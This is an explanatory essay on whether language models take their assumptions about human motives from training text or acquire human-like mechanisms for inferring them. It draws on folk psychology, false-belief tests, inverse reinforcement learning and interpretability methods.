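# Do language models inherit human assumptions about motives from text, or learn human-like machinery for reading them?

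## How people explain behavior, and how language models are trained

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do in terms of their beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. Suppose Dana walks out of a budget meeting and slams the door. A colleague asks what happened, and someone answers, "They cut her project." The answer makes sense to the colleague even though it mentions neither Dana's feelings nor the door. The colleague infers that Dana believes her project has been cut, that she wanted it to go ahead, and that she is angry.

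Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can fill in the same gaps. Given Dana's story, a current model will describe her as angry and usually give a reason. Researchers disagree about where this ability comes from, and the answer depends partly on how people do the same thing.

### What an ordinary explanation contains

An onlooker who explains the slam by Dana's belief, desire and emotion also has to assume that she controls how hard she closes a door, that no draught caught it, that people mind losing work they care about, and that angry people are rough with objects. If the latch sticks and everybody has to slam that door, the noise is not evidence of anger. An interpretive assumption is a premise like these, which links behavior to a motive but can't be learned from the behavior itself.

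The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes that there are none left at home but some at the grocery store. Anyone who attributes that desire and those beliefs to Steve can explain why he has just gone out and predict where he is heading. They can also act on the prediction, by meeting him at the store or preparing a surprise party while he is away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists moral, legal, educational and clinical work among the activities that people think depend on folk psychology, the practice of attributing mental states in this way. For example, a court uses folk psychology when it decides whether a defendant meant to cause harm.

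Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to predict behavior. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models…* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) uses seven categories: beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge, perceptions, and the understanding of non-literal speech such as irony. Many writers use "folk psychology" and "theory of mind" interchangeably, but keeping the first for the practice and the second for the ability behind it is clearer. The word "theory" is unfortunate, because researchers disagree about whether the ability involves anything like a theory.

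### The false-belief task

The standard test of this ability asks where someone will look for an object that was moved without their knowledge. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original in 1983. A child watches a puppet, Maxi, whose mother puts his chocolate in one cupboard, then moves it to another while he is away. When he returns, the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate.

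The right answer is the first cupboard, because Maxi still believes that the chocolate is there. A child who reports where the chocolate really is will name the second one. But a child could also get the right answer for a poor reason, such as always naming the place that came first in the story. To guard against this, a true-belief control changes the story so that Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate, which makes the second cupboard the right answer. A child who always names the first place will now be wrong, although one who always names the real location will be right. Unless they are lucky, children have to keep track of what Maxi saw to get both versions right.

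In the original study, no child between three and four answered the false-belief question correctly. Later work found that children usually start to answer correctly at around age four. By 2001 Henry Wellman and two colleagues could review 178 studies covering 591 experimental conditions. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon called the age of four into question by testing 15-month-old infants without words. They measured how long the infants looked, since infants look longer at events they do not expect. The infants watched an actor hide a toy in one of two boxes, and then the toy moved to the other. Whether or not the actor had noticed the move, the infants looked longer when she reached into the box that did not fit her belief. Some psychologists conclude that infants already understand belief, and that three-year-olds fail the spoken test because they lack the memory, language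 or self-control it requires. Others think infants do something simpler, such as imagining the scene from the actor's side without judging what she believes.

The task also tests less than its fame suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on folk psychology as a theory, children old enough to pass it still have trouble understanding how beliefs combine with desires and what a person will feel on finding out the truth. The story leaves little doubt about what Maxi wants, so the child has to work out what he believes, whereas most of the difficulty in Dana's case is working out what Dana wants.

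### Two accounts of how people do it

Theory-theory is the view that people read minds by applying general knowledge about how minds work. This knowledge is mostly tacit and consists of rough laws. Under one such law, a person who wants an outcome and believes that some action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide to take that action. People can use this law to predict that a boy who wants chocolate and believes it is in the first cupboard will decide to look there. They also need looser generalizations about what people typically do in particular circumstances, which would include premises about anger and doors. Theory-theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman hold that children build it much as scientists build theories, by collecting evidence and testing and revising hypotheses, and also by learning from other people.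 Nativists hold that much of it is innate.

Simulation theory is the view that people read minds by running their own mental processes on another person's situation. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal put forward the modern version in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became one of its most influential defenders. To predict a chess opponent's move, a player imagines having the opponent's position and aims, decides what she would do, and attributes that decision to the opponent. She doesn't need laws about how people decide, because she can use her own decision-making. An engineer can predict how a plane will behave by calculating from aerodynamic theory or by building and testing a model plane. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared simulation to the second method, with the observer's own mind as the model.

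The two accounts predict different mistakes. People who simulate others will sometimes fail to set aside their own knowledge and preferences, so their errors should lean toward their own point of view. People who rely on a faulty theory should make whatever errors its faults produce. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, uses this difference to argue against simulation theory. In one of her examples, a child and an adult sit before two dishes, one holding red and green beads and the other only yellow ones. Someone moves a bead from the red-and-green dish into a bag, under cover. The child knows that the bead is green, but the adult does not. The child is asked what color the adult thinks it is. A child who simulated well would answer that the adult doesn't know, and a child who simulated badly would answer green. Most children said red, and none said yellow. They seem to have applied a rule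 that ignorant people get things wrong.

Adults make these errors too. Saxe cites a study in which husbands and wives rated their own responsibility for good and bad events in their marriage, then predicted their spouse's ratings. People took credit and blame about equally, but expected their spouse to claim more of the good and less of the bad. If they had used their own judgment as a model for their spouse's, they would have predicted the same balance. A general belief that people are self-serving explains the result better.

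Evidence also supports simulation theory. Adults and children both overestimate how much of their own knowledge others share, an error psychologists call the curse of knowledge, and Saxe grants that simulation explains it easily. A later reply, *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, maintains that simulation can also account for the patterns that seem to require a theory. Most researchers now expect some mixture of simulation and theory. In Heal's version, people can simulate the step from wanting sushi to phoning the sushi restaurant, but they need information about a drug to predict what it will do to someone's mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simulation concludes that the evidence does not yet establish how much each process contributes. Psychologists can therefore only partly describe the human mind reading against which a machine's would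 be compared.

### How a language model learns

A language model starts with a much simpler task, called next-token prediction. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "Dana slammed the door because she was", a trained model might give a high probability to "angry", a lower one to "late" and almost none to "Tuesday".

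Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 1.6 for a probability of 0.2 and about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Pretraining repeats this over enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. No one has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the next token, and no one explicitly teaches the model about beliefs or desires.

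Much of that text is about people, however, and it conveys motives in several ways. Some of it states them: "She slammed the door because she was furious about the cut." Novels, biographies, advice columns and court reports are full of such sentences, and to predict them well a model has to get what follows "because" roughly right. In dialogue, people more often hint at motives, dispute them or lie about them. One colleague says that Dana is overreacting, and another says that she has every right to be angry. Other text reports actions without comment: "Dana closed her folder. The door slammed. Nobody spoke for a while." The writer leaves the interpretation to the reader, but what Dana does in the next paragraph will probably depend on how she feels. Pretraining mixes all these kinds of text together and penalizes prediction errors in the same way for each.

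Post-training turns the resulting predictor into an assistant. Keller and Eisenmann describe its main forms. In instruction tuning, the model trains on examples of requests and suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the responses they prefer more likely. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps with logic problems. Post-training is a second way for human opinions about motives to influence the model. If raters prefer charitable explanations of Dana's exit to harsh ones, the model will shift toward charitable explanations, whatever the balance in the pretraining text. An assistant's explanation of someone's behavior may therefore come from either pretraining or post-training.

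### Looking inside the model

A model's answers alone may not reveal how it arrived at them, but researchers can also examine its internal activity. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list through a series of layers. These lists, called internal representations, come to carry information about context. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose numbers may at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" appeared earlier in the text, later layers can remove the animal meaning.

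Attention heads make this possible. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. It computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then adds information from the relevant tokens to the numbers that represent the current token. Every layer has many heads, and different heads can pick up different relations between tokens. To complete "Maxi will look in the" at the end of Maxi's story, some heads must bring forward information from the sentences about the cupboards, because only those sentences contain the answer.

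Researchers can test what a representation contains by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from the model's internal activity. Keller and Eisenmann report a probe that judged whether statements were true with 94% accuracy from the activity in a single layer of Llama-3-8B, a small model. Neuroscientists use much the same method on brain scans, though their data is far coarser because one point in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

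Researchers can address that weakness with causal interventions, in which they change part of a model's internal activity and see whether its answer changes. With Maxi, they might run the model on the version in which he is away, then on the version in which he watches the move, and save the internal activity from the second run. They repeat the first run, but overwrite the activity of one attention head, or of one layer at one word, with the saved values. If the answer switches from the first cupboard to the second, that part of the model carries something the answer depends on. If the answer stays the same, that part probably doesn't, or another part can do the same job. By repeating the swap in many places, researchers can piece together a route through the model from the story to the answer.

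All this still leaves open how a model arrives at a correct explanation of why Dana slammed the door. It may have picked up from its training text how people usually explain slammed doors, along with the assumptions in those explanations. This is roughly the inheritance explanation. Under the machinery explanation, the model may have acquired internal processes like those people use on each other, through learning to predict what people write and do, and worked out her motive as a person would.

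## Why behavior alone does not reveal motives

Dana's colleagues would need assumptions to explain the slammed door even if they had watched her for years and knew how she closes doors in every mood. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete account of what a person would do in every situation fits every possible set of wants, unless the observer adds an assumption that the behavior does not contain. People who infer motives must get such assumptions from somewhere, and so must a language model that infers the same motives.

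### Policies, planners and rewards

The proof concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what an agent wants from what it does. These methods can work well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The project improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But such methods usually assume that people choose well, or at least choose better options more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what observers can learn without that assumption.

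They describe a person with three mathematical objects. A policy, π, specifies the person's action in every situation. A reward function, *R*, represents what the person wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner, *p*, is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. Dana's reward function might put a high value on her project, while her planner would include her temper, her habits and her mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if *p*(*R*) = π, that is, if a person with those wants and that way of acting on them would behave exactly as observed.

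The observer sees only the policy and has to infer the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so further observation couldn't help. Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The one-line proof chooses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Suppose someone claims that Dana wanted her project cut. This claim fits everything she has ever done if her planner produces the same behavior whatever she wants. Her behavior can't rule out such a planner, though most people would find it absurd.

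A machine that tried to serve Dana using only her behavior could therefore go badly wrong. A policy's regret is the gap between the reward it earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst regret possible. Since Dana's behavior excludes no reward function, the machine can't rule out that this one is hers.

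Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities, which arise even when the agent is perfectly rational. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Rawat and Rust also describe shifting reward between a situation and those that follow it, which leaves behavior the same, although the altered rewards may lead to different behavior once the environment changes. Experiments can reduce this kind of ambiguity, because a rational agent's choices in two environments that work differently enough fix its rewards up to a constant. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found can't be removed this way, because an unknown planner can be made to fit the behavior in any number of environments.

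### Why simplicity does not help

An obvious reply is to throw out planners that look contrived. Scientists do something similar when they apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three explanations of any policy that are very short and useless:

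- The person has no preferences. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner has the behavior hard-coded.
- The person is fully rational. Whatever action the policy gives has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the highest. Dana slams the door because slamming it at that moment is exactly what she wants.
- The person is fully anti-rational. Whatever the policy gives has a reward of −1, everything else has 0, and the planner picks the lowest. Dana hates everything she does and always does the worst thing available.

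Simplicity arguably won't eliminate these three explanations. Any compatible pair of planner and reward function contains the policy, since applying the planner to the reward function produces it. Applying a function takes very little code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three explanations consists of the policy plus a short addition, such as "give a reward of 1 for doing this", so all three are close to the minimum length.

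The sensible explanation is the pair of planner and reward function that people would accept as a fair account of Dana's wants and failings. We can reverse the sign of every reward and replace the planner with one that treats any reward function as the original planner would treat its negative. The two reversals cancel out, so the new pair produces the same behavior, but under it Dana wants the opposite of everything she wanted under the original. The change adds almost no length to the explanation, because searching for the lowest value takes no more code than searching for the highest.

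Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is much longer than the minimum. It has to specify how far each of a person's decisions falls short of what they want, and human biases are intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to get such details right and also settle what counts as a mistake. People differ on this. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. So the sensible pair seems to contain information about whoever is judging Dana, as well as about Dana.

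This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. An explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce a complicated policy. If brains contain something like wants and a flawed planner, a program that spells out both might be the shortest description of what people do. The three useless explanations would then be slightly longer, because each must include some description of the policy. Even so, the sensible pair and its sign-reversed opposite would differ by at most a few symbols. Which of them came out shorter could depend on the programming language, so length is a poor basis for deciding whether Dana wanted her project to survive.

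Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it remains when a program's running time is counted along with its length. They concede that someone could design a programming language in which the sensible pair is the shortest, but the designer would already need to know which pair that was.

### Coffee and tea

A small example shows what a premise can and can't settle. Sam chooses between coffee and tea every morning, and takes coffee 80% of the time. Since he doesn't always do the same thing, his planner has to allow for chance. The usual choice is a softmax planner, which makes an option more likely the more reward it brings:

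*P*(coffee) = exp(*b* × R_coffee) / [exp(*b* × R_coffee) + exp(*b* × R_tea)]

The number *b* measures Sam's rationality. At *b* = 0 he chooses at random, and as *b* rises he picks the better drink more reliably. If *b* is negative, he tends to pick the worse one. Dividing the probability of coffee by that of tea and taking the logarithm gives

*b* × (R_coffee − R_tea) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

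Sam's choices fix this product but neither of the two numbers in it.

| Assumed *b* | R_coffee − R_tea | Resulting picture of Sam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | He prefers coffee |
| 2 | 0.69 | He prefers coffee half as strongly, but follows his preference more reliably |
| −1 | −1.39 | He prefers tea, and tends to choose what he likes less |

All three versions of Sam drink coffee on 80% of mornings. Watching him for another ten years would give a more precise estimate of that rate, but would not help us tell which row of the table describes him.

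If we assume that *b* is greater than zero, we can rule out the last row and every other version in which Sam prefers tea. We then know that he prefers coffee, but not how strongly. The difference is 13.9 at *b* = 0.1 and 0.14 at *b* = 10, so losing his coffee could matter to Sam a great deal or hardly at all.

Some comparisons are possible without knowing *b*. If Sam takes coffee over water 90% of the time, the product for that choice is ln 9, or about 2.20. His preference for coffee over water is then about 1.6 times as strong as his preference for coffee over tea, as long as *b* is positive and the same in both cases. Comparing people is harder. If Sam's sister takes coffee over tea only 60% of the time, her preference may be weaker than his, or it may be just as strong and she may choose more carelessly.

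The mornings when Sam drinks tea are ambiguous too. Computer scientists often treat such choices as noise, or as small failures to pick the better option. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula by assuming that people always choose what they want most, but that their wants shift for reasons the observer can't see. If so, Sam makes no mistakes, and on one morning in five he wants tea.

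### Interpretive assumptions

The premise that *b* is positive is an interpretive assumption. In the theorem's terms, an interpretive assumption restricts the planner, the reward function or the relation between them. Behavior can't confirm or refute it, because explanations that violate it fit the behavior just as well. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. "People mostly choose what they want" is an example, which in Sam's case amounts to *b* > 0, but "Sam drinks coffee on 80% of mornings" is not, since anyone can check it by watching him.

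Researchers can also make assumptions about the reward function. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that servers want to win the game. This assumption, along with some restrictions on what the servers might believe, let them infer how the servers thought each direction of serve would affect their chances. Rawat and Rust warn that one common assumption of this kind, that the reward of some reference action is known, is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit the observed behavior perfectly and still mispredict behavior in new conditions.

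The computer scientist Stuart Russell has questioned how much the theorem matters in practice, since it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he won a chess game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong relates this objection in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* and agrees about Kasparov. But he adds that he has played chess against his young daughter, tried to lose to encourage her, and sometimes won by accident. People tell the two cases apart by what they know about championships, prize money and parents. The theorem implies that they can't get all of this knowledge from the moves alone.

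### How people supply the premise

People routinely judge what others want and how sensibly they act, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Psychologists have tried to state some of these assumptions. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) say that an observer works backward from actions to the goal behind them, much as the visual system works backward from an image to the scene that produced it. They describe both problems as ill-posed, so solving them takes strong prior knowledge.

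In their model the observer starts with a planner, which gives the probability of each action for every goal the agent might have, and a prior, which gives the probability of each goal before the agent has moved. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

*P*(goal | actions, environment) ∝ *P*(actions | goal, environment) × *P*(goal | environment)

The planner implements what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the principle of rationality, the expectation that agents will pursue their desires efficiently, given their beliefs. Baker and colleagues tested the model with animations of agents moving through simple mazes. Each step carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal, so a rational agent takes the shortest route. The softmax planner adds some noise to the agent's choices, and its parameter β plays the same role as Sam's *b*.

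A simple example shows how much the inference depends on that parameter. A woman stands between a café on her left and a bank on her right, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be her goal. Suppose a step toward her goal is worth one unit more to her than a step away from it. With β = 1, she steps toward her goal 73% of the time, so a step to the left raises the probability that her goal is the café from 50% to 73%. With β = 2 the probability rises to 88%, but with β = −1 it falls to 27%, and the observer concludes that her goal is probably the bank. The observer has to assume a value for β, or at least its sign, before treating her step as evidence for either goal.

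The prior over goals also matters. If the woman turns and runs back the way she came, she may be behaving erratically, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand. Baker and colleagues compared versions of the model that allowed goals to change or to include stops along the way, and found that inverse planning predicted people's judgments quite accurately. These results are evidence that people assume others are roughly rational, at least in simple mazes, but they don't show that the assumption is true.

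Infant studies that Baker and colleagues review suggest that something like this assumption appears very early. Babies between six and twelve months old expected moving shapes to take an efficient route to a goal, and to change that route when the surroundings changed. Infants that young can't have learned this expectation from spoken explanations. The studies leave open whether it is innate or comes from the infants' own experience of acting.

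### Evolution, brains and data

Facts other than behavior might supply the missing premise. A reader commenting on Armstrong's essay proposed natural selection. Because evolution shaped human beings, their wants should roughly track reproductive success, and their planners should be efficient in the environments where they evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, that many biases are sensible uses of limited mental effort in ancestral conditions. They object that the project looks extremely difficult in practice and that it assumes people share evolution's goals, which they plainly do not. Someone who uses contraception all their life isn't failing to get what they want. Evolutionary history can still make some planners more plausible than others. But inferring what Sam wants from what selection favored is itself an interpretive assumption, so the reader's proposal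 concerns where the premise comes from and does not refute the theorem.

Looking inside the agent is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and he has been betting confidently. She stays in. She may want Bob's money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because his manner suggests that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell them apart by reading her code. A program that wanted the money would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it was above one half, while one that wanted to flatter Bob would estimate it from his behavior and stay in if it was below one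 half.

This works only if the parts of the program represent what they seem to represent. A variable labeled "chance of winning" might track something else, and neurons have no labels. Internal evidence can reveal more than behavior does, but anyone who uses it has to justify how they interpret the internal parts.

Another suggestion is to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated agents on small grids with seven squares that carried positive or negative rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. A neural network had to learn how the agents planned and use this to infer what they wanted. The researchers scored each inferred reward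 function by how much true reward an ideal planner could earn with it, as a percentage of the maximum.

The researchers trained the network in two ways. In one, it first learned from thousands of agents whose rewards were known, and it scored 89.5% on average. In the other, it had no known rewards, but started as an imitation of a perfectly rational planner and then adjusted to the data, and it scored 86.4%. Both did better than assuming that the agents were perfectly rational (67.0%) or noisily rational (79.7%). When the researchers removed the rational starting point and had the network learn the planner and rewards together from scratch, the score fell to 2.6%.

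Yet after the researchers rearranged the walls, the network without help predicted 72.4% of a rational agent's moves, while the version that started from rationality predicted 63.6%. The network without help had learned what the agent would do but almost nothing about what the agent wanted, as we would expect from the theorem. Predicting people well is therefore not enough to show that a system has identified their motives.

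*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) got much better results by training a network to infer rewards directly from behavior. It came close to the maximum score on the grids for every type of agent. In a harder test, a simulated robot arm reached toward a goal but never picked up the object it was supposed to move there. A robot trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

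But every training example was labeled with the correct rewards, and the method requires new behavior to be of the same kind as the behavior in training. In a simulation, the programmer knows the rewards. For real people, someone has to say what Dana or Sam wanted before the network can learn from the example. Whoever does so relies on interpretive assumptions, which are then built into the labels instead of the algorithm.

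### When the premise is wrong

Later theoretical work has mostly examined how much can be inferred under each assumption and how much error a false assumption causes. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, a 2022 analysis by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed that a wrong model of how people act on what they want almost always leads to wrong inferred rewards. Another study found that in settings with continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions for how far a person's behavior can depart from each standard model before the inferences fail. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis of ambiguity to agents that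 do not discount the future at a constant rate, as seems to be true of people who give in to temptation.

Irrationality can also help an observer who understands it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a person can try for either of two rewards, but only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behavior doesn't show which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The observer learns more from the over-optimistic person, but only if they know the person is over-optimistic.

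Motives are also hard to infer when people are still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers agents whose choices improve until, on average, they do about as well as the best fixed strategy. Their behavior shows which action they prefer in each situation, but generally not how they rank the others. An observer who assumes the agent is a softmax planner can infer much more, but a perfect softmax planner would have to know the exact value of every option, which no person does.

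*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) drops the assumption that a person is equally rational about everything. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup might attend closely to keeping it level and hardly at all to its distance from a laptop. In effect, *b* is high for keeping the cup level and close to zero for its distance from the laptop, so the demonstration gives almost no evidence of how much the person cares about the laptop. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, so the robot puts the preferences it has inferred into words.

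## What "inherited from text" and "human-like machinery" each claim

The inheritance explanation traces a model's premises about motives to the explanations in its training text, while the machinery explanation credits the model with internal processes like the ones people use. The two claims sound like rivals, but they mostly concern different things, which three questions help to separate:

- Origin: did the premises come from stated explanations, or from the pressure to predict what people do?
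- Form: does the model hold associations tied to particular words and situations, or a computation that it can reuse?
- Resemblance: does the model work out motives in the way that people do?

The inheritance explanation answers only the question of origin. The machinery explanation answers all three. It holds that the pressure to predict produced a reusable computation and that this computation resembles human thinking. The two therefore conflict only over origin, and even there a model might have learned some premises from explanations in text and others from predicting behavior. The inheritance explanation doesn't imply that the model merely stores phrases, though the word "inherited" may suggest it.

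### Origin

Pretraining penalizes errors in the same way whether a text explains behavior or only records it, so the question of origin is which parts of the text a model learned an assumption about motives from. On one definition, an assumption is inherited if a model trained on the same text without the explanations would lack it.

This definition can fail when a model could learn the same premise from more than one source. Suppose that explanations and plain records of behavior are each enough to teach a model that angry people are rough with objects. Removing the explanations would then change nothing, even if the original model learned the premise from them. Removing explanations can therefore show that a model needed them to learn a premise, but not that they played no part.

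Descriptions of behavior can also imply explanations for it, so a text can pass on its writer's view of people without stating anyone's motives. "Slammed" hints at temper in a way that "closed loudly" does not, and verbs such as "hide", "help" and "chase" imply a purpose.

Other motives are almost never stated. In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) give the example of Henry, who reluctantly switches off the television and picks up a textbook shortly before his mother comes in. When she asks what he has been doing, he says, "Reading." They argue that texts rarely explain the intentions behind such lies, so a model is unlikely to learn a direct link from the remark to the motive and may have to rely on descriptions of how the characters feel. With an indirect request, it can learn from what happens next,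 as when one character says that it's cold and another closes the window. A model that learned to understand people this way would learn more from predicting behavior than from reading explanations.

Assumptions that a model learns from raters during post-training are much like those inherited from text, because the model gets them secondhand from people's judgments. They aren't strictly inherited from text, though, since the raters write no explanations.

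### Form

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, use multiplication to illustrate the question of form. A program can multiply by looking up each pair of numbers in a stored table or by carrying out a procedure. Adding missing products to the table raises the program's score, but the program still only looks up answers. Hu and colleagues worry that something similar happens when developers update a model on the test questions it got wrong.

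Associations can also produce the right answer to a question about belief. In another of their examples, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could correctly say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere between a table and a procedure. A model that links "slammed" with anger will also infer anger from a slammed laptop, even if its training text never mentioned one. A reusable computation also represents the relevant facts separately and combines them, so that changing one fact has the right effect on every answer that depends on it. If we add the sticking latch to Dana's story, a bare association still yields anger, but a computation that accounts for how much control Dana had over the noise yields a weaker inference of anger and a different prediction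 about how she will close the next door.

We often can't determine from scores alone which form a model relies on. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 (2023) counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is the more common number in text. The model may have counted roughly and then leaned toward the common number, or it may have mostly guessed round numbers.

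Learning from written explanations may require a model to work out motives, because the people who wrote the explanations had to do so first. Word frequencies are mostly enough to complete a stock phrase about a slammed door. But suppose the last chapter of a novel explains that a loyal clerk burned the company's ledgers because of a debt from the second chapter and a letter he misread in the ninth. No earlier text contains this explanation. To give it a high probability, a model has to combine the clues and reach the novelist's conclusion. Training on explanations could therefore build machinery for reading motives, just as training on behavior could.

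But a language model doesn't have to build human-like machinery. Similarly, a program trained on solved multiplication problems needs some way to multiply new numbers, but it doesn't have to carry digits as schoolchildren do.

### Resemblance

Hu and colleagues define two ways a model could resemble people. A person who sees actions *A* uses some process *f* to attribute mental states *M*, while a model given the same actions uses a process *f′* to attribute mental states *M′*. In behavior-matching, the model gives the same answers as people (*M* = *M′*). In computation-matching, it also reaches them by the same process (*f* = *f′*). A researcher who says that a model "has" theory of mind may mean either. Some mean something stronger, that the shared computation is a theory of how minds produce actions, which the observer runs in reverse to infer mental states from actions.

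They illustrate the gap between behavior and computation with a robot. Psychologists sometimes test whether an animal or a child recognizes itself in a mirror by putting a red dot on its forehead and seeing whether it touches the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would show neither that it recognizes itself nor that the test is useless for children.

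Hu and colleagues think this distinction explains much of the disagreement about language models. Most favorable studies show that models give the same answers as people, while most unfavorable ones use altered stories to argue that models reach those answers differently. The altered stories don't settle the question either, because people also do worse on some of them, so a model that reasoned as people do should too.

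Calling two computations "the same" requires specifying the level of detail at which they are compared. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels in 1982. As Ku and colleagues explain, the computational level concerns the problem a system solves and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns how those steps happen physically. All birds obey the same aerodynamics, but different species use different patterns of flapping and soaring, which are like different algorithms for one problem. A single algorithm can also be physically implemented in different ways. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the examples of Python code on a laptop and a person sorting index cards by hand.

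Resemblance at the computational level is too easy a requirement, because anything that infers motives well enough would meet it, even an enormous lookup table. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on what language models can teach linguists, reports the same objection from several critics, that matching human behavior at this level isn't by itself evidence about the levels below. Requiring resemblance at the implementation level is too strict, because no language model has neurons and synapses.

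"Human-like" should therefore refer to the algorithmic level. By that standard, a model reading Maxi's story should represent roughly what people represent, including what Maxi saw, believes and wants. It should keep these separate from the facts about the chocolate and combine them in a similar way, so that its answers change when people's would and go wrong under similar conditions. It need not take the same number of steps as a person or do the processing in one specialized place. If models track false beliefs with a general mechanism for detecting divergence, as the title of *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) indicates, they could still partly meet this standard.

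The standard is open to argument. Ku and colleagues place Bayesian models of the mind, which include inverse planning, at the computational level. A language model whose judgments fit inverse planning as well as people's do may therefore share only the problem and its ideal solution with people. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and that no single way of dividing a network into parts is correct for every purpose. A model could, like people, represent someone's beliefs separately from reality but retrieve those beliefs differently. Anyone claiming a resemblance should therefore name the account of human mind reading they rely on.

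### How the answers combine

A model can learn folk psychology from what people write and also reason with it. Whether that makes the model human-like depends on how people understand other minds. If theory-theory is right, people reason from general knowledge about minds, and a model that learned this knowledge from text and reasoned with it in a similar way would resemble them. The resemblance would be much weaker if simulation theory is right, because people would be using their own decision-making where the model uses general knowledge.

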